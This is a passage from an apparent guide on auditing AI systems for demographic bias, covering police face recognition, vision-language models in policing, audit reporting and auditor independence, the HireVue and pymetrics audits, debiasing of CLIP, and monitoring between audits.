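An unbiased algorithm can still produce unequal results if police search for or scan people from some groups more often, or store more of their images. Auditors need to measure each of these separately because they have different remedies.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated how the mix of people police search for affects the false matches they get. It reweighted its searches for people who were not in the database to match the ethnicity and gender of people arrested. The table compares each group's share of the reweighted searches with its share of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70.

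| Group | Share of people searched for | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When the laboratory instead searched for equal numbers of people from each group, Black women made up 37% of the false matches and white men 4%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But the algorithm still has an effect, since Black women's share of the false matches is about nine times their share of the searches. The evenly split test database probably exaggerates this disparity, because a real database would contain fewer Black women to match.

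The database can add its own bias. HMICFRS found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. If police arrest one group more often without bringing charges, more of its innocent members remain in the database and can come up as false matches. An auditor should therefore count, for each group, the images that police no longer have grounds to keep. The same check applies to a live system's watchlist.

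Officers also choose whom to scan. In 2025, South Wales Police officers used phones to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that 24% of the people scanned were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested. Relative to population, officers were about four times as likely to scan someone from an ethnic minority as a white person. Relative to arrests, they were about 2.5 times as likely, though arrests also reflect police decisions. Replacing the algorithm would not change either ratio. If the algorithm's false match rate were also twice as high for ethnic minorities, their risk of a false match would be about eight times that of white people.

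Camera placement has the same effect in live systems, so an auditor should record where police put the cameras and who walked past, not just who triggered an alert. Essex Police paused its live system over a problem in the tool itself. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. Even if every identification is correct, such a gap means wanted people from other groups are more likely to go unnoticed. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) states that Essex had found potential accuracy and bias risks before the regulator's own audit.

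The error rate that police publish also depends on whether they divide errors by faces scanned or by alerts. Bot Mutiny reports that a trial of live face recognition in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, or about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces. But if only the alerts that led to the 122 arrests were correct, 9 of 131 alerts, or 7%, were wrong. The first figure describes the risk to a passer-by, and the second shows how far officers can trust an alert. An audit should report both for each group.

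### VLMs that describe, search and report

The evidence about police uses of VLMs is mostly indirect. In tests described earlier, VLMs linked faces from some groups with crime or terrorism, and mentioned race more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. These results give good reason to suspect bias in police tools, but none of the studies tested a police product on police footage. The study of emergency dispatch tested only text models.

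Companies already market searches that go beyond faces. Bot Mutiny describes how VIDIZMO pitched a Tennessee police official a platform that could search camera footage "by face, vehicle, or object". Such a product may or may not contain a VLM, so buyers should ask. Report-writing tools also vary. Axon's Draft One wrote police reports from body-camera audio when it launched in 2024, so an audit of that version would need to test how it handles accents and transcripts, not pictures.

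Text search has the same threshold problem as face matching. If police use a contrastive model to find the 20 best matches for "a man with a knife", it returns 20 pictures even when nobody has a knife. An auditor should therefore run many searches for things that the footage doesn't contain and record who appears in the results. One search is not enough, because an uneven result can occur by chance. If the footage shows equal numbers of Black and white people and a search returns 14 Black people and 6 white people, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

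The table lists tests that police should require before using a VLM.

| Use | Test | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a suspect | Film different volunteers in the same clothes and place | Wrong details, and how often the description mentions race |
| Searching footage by text | Search for objects or clothes that don't appear in the footage | How often the search returns someone, and whom |
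| Flagging behaviour | Have volunteers perform the same ordinary actions, and include people with a tremor or an unusual gait | False flags per hour of footage |
| Drafting a report | Film the same scripted police stop with different people | Claims of aggression or resistance that the recording doesn't support |
| Reviewing the output | Give officers correct and false results, with and without the VLM's written reasons | The share of false results that officers reject |

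The behaviour test also has to check whether people agree on which clips show "suspicious" behaviour. If they don't, the auditor has no correct answers to compare the tool's flags with, and an ethical review should reject this use.

Auditors should test the whole chain of tools as well, because police can feed one tool's output into the next. Suppose a VLM describes a 45-year-old South Asian man at a poorly lit scene as "a young Black man in a dark hoodie". An officer searches other cameras for that description, picks a clear picture of someone who fits it, and runs a face search. The search may correctly identify the person in the picture, and a test of the face search alone would count that as a success, even though he is not the man at the scene.

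Finding pictures for these tests will take work, since FHIBE's terms forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools. Police could use their own cameras to film consenting volunteers at night and from the usual height, which would also make the test more realistic than one based on portraits.

UK law may eventually require such tests. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, proposes a statute covering biometrics, face recognition and "similar technologies", with an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The statute should explicitly cover searches by clothing, because a search for someone in a red jacket can also lead police to arrest the wrong person. The EU's limits on biometric identification may not cover such searches.

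## Reporting results, correcting faults and auditing again

An audit report should let someone who distrusts the auditor check the result. That reader needs to know which system the auditor tested, with which settings, on whom and under what constraints.

### What the report must contain

*Audit Cards* recommends that auditors report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Its researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025. Thirteen contained nothing about access, and 17 contained nothing about how the evaluators were selected or paid. Few of the 20 reports were bias audits, but the same omissions would make a bias audit hard to judge.

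A bias audit also has to report label sources, group sizes, missing data, refusals and untested groups. The table is an invented half-page report on the retail chain's interview scorer, with one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Scorer 3.2, with the provider's model of 14 September 2026 and speech recogniser 2.1 |
| Use | Rejecting UK applicants for shop jobs who score below 80 |
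| Settings | Temperature 0.7, one run per interview, full prompt in an annex |
| People and labels | 458 paid volunteers whom a panel judged qualified without seeing their scores; first language self-reported |
| Limit set in advance | The scorer may wrongly reject at most 10% of qualified people in any group |
| English speakers | 15 of 300 rejected (5%, true rate at most 8%): passed |
| Polish speakers | 24 of 120 rejected (20%, true rate at least 14%): failed |
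| British Sign Language users | 0 of 11 rejected (true rate at most 24%): not established |
| Missing data | 19 people gave no first language; the scorer rejected 3 of them |
| Refusals | No score for another 2 English speakers and 6 Polish speakers |
| Not tested | Panjabi and Urdu speakers; combinations of language with age, sex or disability |
| Access and independence | Outputs, scores and transcripts, but no weights; the chain paid in advance, and the auditor chose the volunteers and may publish |
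| Decision | Recruiters watch every interview that scores below 80 until a new recogniser passes this test |
| Expires | On any change of model, prompt, recogniser, pass mark or applicant pool, or on 1 December 2027 |

With these entries, a reader can test the conclusion. Even if all 16 people who passed without stating a language were Polish speakers, the scorer would still have rejected 24 of 136 Polish speakers, or 18%, so missing labels can't explain the failure. The reader can also see that the scorer gave no score to about 5% of Polish speakers and fewer than 1% of English speakers, which is a second problem.

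### What auditors can find with different access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system the auditor can see. The table applies its categories to a bias audit.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black box") | Compare results for different people and for counterfactual pairs | Which component caused a gap |
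| Scores or probabilities ("grey box") | Test other pass marks and find gaps too small to change a result | Most of the model's internal associations |
| Weights and internal activity ("white box") | Search efficiently for rare failures and trace a bias through the layers | Who applies, and what recruiters do with the scores |
| Deployment logs, training data and documents ("outside the box") | Measure who lost an interview and trace faults to the data | How the system would treat people who have not used it |

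Scores can reveal a problem that pass rates don't. Suppose two groups both pass 50% of the time when the pass mark is 80, but half of one group's passing scores are 80 or 81. Raising the mark to 82 would cut that group's pass rate to 25%.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least access to the system's outputs, because they are concrete evidence about that specific system. That holds only if the auditor tests the version that customers use. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to those questions without correcting the underlying fault. An auditor can reduce this risk by sending some tests unannounced through an ordinary customer account.

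Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can analyze a company's weights without being able to copy them. For the interview scorer, though, deployment logs are more useful than weights because only the logs show which real applicants the chain rejected.

### Who pays, who chooses the data and who may publish

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, and 29% of those auditors' reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit.

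For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had another agency recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report false compliance, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, nobody can tell how much each contributed. A bias audit could copy the whole package, with a second team rerunning a random fifth of the tests.

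Raji and colleagues cite similar evidence from other industries. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to produce more favourable audits, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Regularly rotating auditors has had mixed results, since a new auditor has to learn how the company works. Alternatively, a public body could appoint private auditors. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), this should reduce conflicts of interest but could cause delays and possibly reduce access.

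#### Two commissioned audits of hiring tools

HireVue, the video-interview company, and pymetrics, which screens applicants with games, both paid for audits that they could show to customers.

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy | Researchers at Northeastern University |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, documents and data |
| Choice of target | HireVue chose the use case | The auditors examined seven models, some picked at random |
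| Publication | HireVue required readers to accept a nondisclosure agreement | The auditors kept the right to publish |

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that the work was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms. ORCAA examined only one use of them and accepted HireVue's word that it had made the promised fixes. When HireVue (2021) announced the audit, it quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit, and notes that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models directly.

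The pymetrics audit was more thorough but narrow in scope. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether pymetrics' process ensured that every model met the four-fifths rule on test data before launch, and concluded that it did. Raji and colleagues object that pymetrics helped frame the questions. The later study of 4.2 million applications gives a stronger reason for caution, because it found adverse impact in some positions. The audit's conclusion could be right about the test data and still reveal little about an employer's own applicants.

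Buyers may not notice such limits. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes employers who ask whether a tool has been audited, receive a report that it passed and move on. Raji and colleagues cite a policing example, Clearview AI, which advertised "100%" accuracy for all demographic groups while facing legal action over how it obtained its face data. New York's published hiring audits can also be falsely reassuring.

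Commissioned audits are still worth having, because a company that pays for one usually grants access that outsiders can't get. ORCAA points out that HireVue had no duty to commission an audit, and that most companies don't commission one. Without such an audit, the public may also hear nothing about a tool's bias. Brookings recalls that Amazon found its CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually dropped it, but the public learned of this only years later, from a reporter.

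Brookings recommends that the company pay the auditor before it sees the results, have no other business with the auditor, and agree in advance that the auditor must keep only a narrow range of information secret. The auditor should also choose which models to test. If these conditions are not met, a buyer should treat a favourable report as the provider's own claim.

### Decisions after a bad result

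An audit plan should state what will happen if the system fails. According to ORCAA, HireVue had a rule against releasing any assessment with clear evidence of adverse impact. If the evidence was inconclusive, it advised customers not to reject anyone based on the score.

HireVue used a weaker definition of a clear pass. An impact ratio above 0.8 could be enough with 50 people in each group and 400 overall. If 21 of 50 people in one group pass and the other group's true pass rate is 50%, the measured ratio is 0.84, but the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.57.

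Each possible decision needs its own evidence.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Both kinds of error for every group at the new setting, on data not used to choose it | It reduces one error and increases the other |
| Restrict the use | Proof that the fault stays within the excluded task, and that affected people have an equally good alternative | Those people wait longer or get a worse service |
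| Retrain the model or replace a part | A full new audit, including the groups that passed before | New gaps appear elsewhere |
| Add human review | Reviewers' errors for each group on cases with known answers | Reviewers accept whatever the system suggests |
| Withdraw the system | A serious harm with no proven fix, and a check on what will replace the system | The replacement is no fairer |

Decision-makers also need this evidence before they undo a fix. UK police chiefs reversed an increase in their face-matching threshold without checking how many good leads had been lost because of it.

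A fix can also move harm to a stage that nobody measures. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little to score. Candidates from ethnic minorities gave very short answers more often, so reviewers received more of their videos. HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA doesn't report whether those candidates then passed more or less often. If, for example, reviewers had passed 40% of them and the algorithm passed 10%, minority candidates would have got fewer interviews even though the measured result improved.

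In December 2020, HireVue was still removing facial analysis from older models as each came up for its annual review. A report should therefore date each fix, list the versions that contain it, and describe what happens to people whom the old version rejected.

### What debiasing achieves and what it costs

Debiasing methods try to reduce a model's social associations, often without retraining it. CLIP, for example, represents each phrase as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "a photo of a male doctor" from the list for "a photo of a female doctor" gives a gender direction. Removing that direction from the list for "a photo of a doctor" makes it equally similar to the male and female lists, but may also remove useful meaning.

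*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for balancing the removal of gender information against similarity to the original list. Suppose a list has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the gender direction and 0.8 at right angles to it. Removing the gender component completely leaves a similarity of 0.80 to the original. The formula keeps a gender component of 0.24, which leaves a similarity of 0.92. The remaining gender component is then about 40% of its original size, and the loss of similarity is about 40% of the loss from complete removal.

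They compared methods on a large version of CLIP by searching two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. Accuracy is the share of searches that returned the right picture in the top five. Skew measures over-representation in the top 1,000 results. A skew of 0 means that every group appears in proportion to its share of the collection.

| Method | COCO: accuracy | COCO: skew by gender and skin tone | Flickr30K: accuracy | Flickr30K: skew by gender |
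|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 13.4 | 91.0% | 20.3 |
| Orth-Cali | 75.2% | 13.8 | 85.3% | 14.3 |
| CLIP-clip | 76.1% | 9.9 | 87.7% | 11.7 |
| Lian and colleagues | 81.1% | 10.1 | 90.4% | 11.8 |

The new method achieved nearly the lowest skew and lost much less accuracy than the older ones. But large gaps remained when the task was sorting pictures of people into categories. In the worst category, the true positive rates for men and women differed by 49.8 percentage points before debiasing and 47.5 after. The method's mathematical guarantee applies only to similarity inside the model, so it doesn't ensure accuracy on a real task.

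Researchers also disagree about which part of a model to correct. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing CLIP's image encoder eliminated the gender gap on one test, with accuracy of about 96%. On a harder test, the gap fell from 0.30 to 0.08 or 0.27, depending on the method. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) found that correcting the text encoder worked better in one version of CLIP, while correcting the image encoder did in another. The study tested only perceived gender and age, because it had too few samples for some other traits.

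Al Sahili and colleagues show how a fix can harm people while improving a fairness score. They applied Bias Prompts, which Lian and colleagues call Orth-Cali, to the smaller version of CLIP. Skew is again the gap between two groups' figures divided by the lower figure.

After the fix, gender skew in crime labels on FairFace portraits fell from 1.19 to 0.11, but racial skew rose from 1.81 to 2.95. The share of all portraits labelled criminal rose from 8% to 28%. With equal numbers of men and women, that implies rates for the two sexes of roughly 5% and 11% before the fix and 27% and 30% after it, so the model became more equal between the sexes by labelling far more of both as criminals.

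Retraining can do better, as CMAC-MMD did when it reduced missed skin cancers, but it needs the same checks.

### Why an earlier result does not carry over

Al Sahili and colleagues also compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open family of models trained in the same way but on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. Both families have a version with a smaller image encoder and one with a larger one. The table gives results for crime labels on FairFace after training on 400 million image-text pairs. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming equal numbers of men and women.

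| Model | Gender skew | Portraits labelled criminal | Approximate rates for the two genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 1.19 | 8% | 5% and 11% |
| CLIP, larger | 0.23 | 13% | 12% and 14% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 0.45 | 6% | 5% and 7% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 2.18 | 3% | 1% and 5% |

The larger encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP but raised it almost fivefold in OpenCLIP. A buyer who generalised from CLIP would have wrongly expected the larger OpenCLIP model to be fairer. The buyer would also have missed that the larger CLIP model labelled more men and more women as criminals, while the larger OpenCLIP model labelled fewer of both.

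The pattern isn't uniform even within OpenCLIP. When the training data grew to 2 billion pairs, the larger encoder still had more gender skew than the smaller one on FairFace (2.65 against 1.07) but less on PATA's photographs of people in scenes (1.24 against 1.98). One of the paper's summary tables repeats CLIP's changes in an OpenCLIP row, so these figures come from the results for each model.

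A fix that works on one model can make another more biased. Bias Prompts nearly eliminated gender skew in the smaller CLIP model but raised it from 0.23 to 1.09 in the larger one. A fix can also fail in another language. Debiasing SigLIP-2, for example, strengthened its crime associations in Xhosa.

### When to audit again

*Audit Cards* recommends that a report state what would make its results obsolete. How much work a new audit takes depends on what has changed.

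| Change | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| Model version, including a debiased one | Repeat the whole audit |
| Prompt or speech recogniser | Score the same recordings again and compare results for every group |
| Pass mark | Recalculate pass rates and errors from saved scores, then check that reviewers can handle the new workload |
| Applicants, such as a new country, language or job | Recruit volunteers from the new population and add local tests |
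| No known change | Repeat the main tests yearly |

A provider may update a hosted model without telling its customers. The chain can watch for this by scoring a fixed set of recordings every week and investigating any shift larger than the normal variation between runs. The auditor should keep some recordings secret and replace them over time, so the provider can't adjust the system to pass a familiar test.

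### Monitoring and complaints between audits

Between audits, the chain should track these figures for each job and, where it has lawful labels, for each group:

- pass rates, with the number of people whose group is unknown
- interviews that receive no score or go to a human reviewer
- applicants who start an interview but don't finish it
- decisions that recruiters overturn
- complaints, and requests for another kind of interview

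HireVue found signs in its own records that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, a problem that pass rates alone would not show.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the chain tests one stable, fair pass rate every month at the 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could use a stricter level of 0.4% for each monthly check and still investigate any large gap that persists.

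Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But they cite evidence, too, that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods report fewer problems with their streets. A low number of complaints from a group is therefore not evidence that the system treats that group well.

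The chain should tell applicants before the interview that it uses an automated scorer. When it sends them the result, it should explain how to challenge it. Applicants should be able to complain by phone, in writing or in sign language, and in the main languages they speak. After a complaint, a recruiter who has not seen the score should watch the interview and have the power to change the decision.

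Applicants in the UK can also complain to the ICO about how their data was used or bring a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal. The chain's notice should give the time limit for a tribunal claim, because an internal complaint doesn't normally extend it.

The chain should not expect complainants to prove a pattern. If a Polish speaker reports a garbled transcript, the chain should reassess that person and then check a sample of other Polish speakers' transcripts from the same period.
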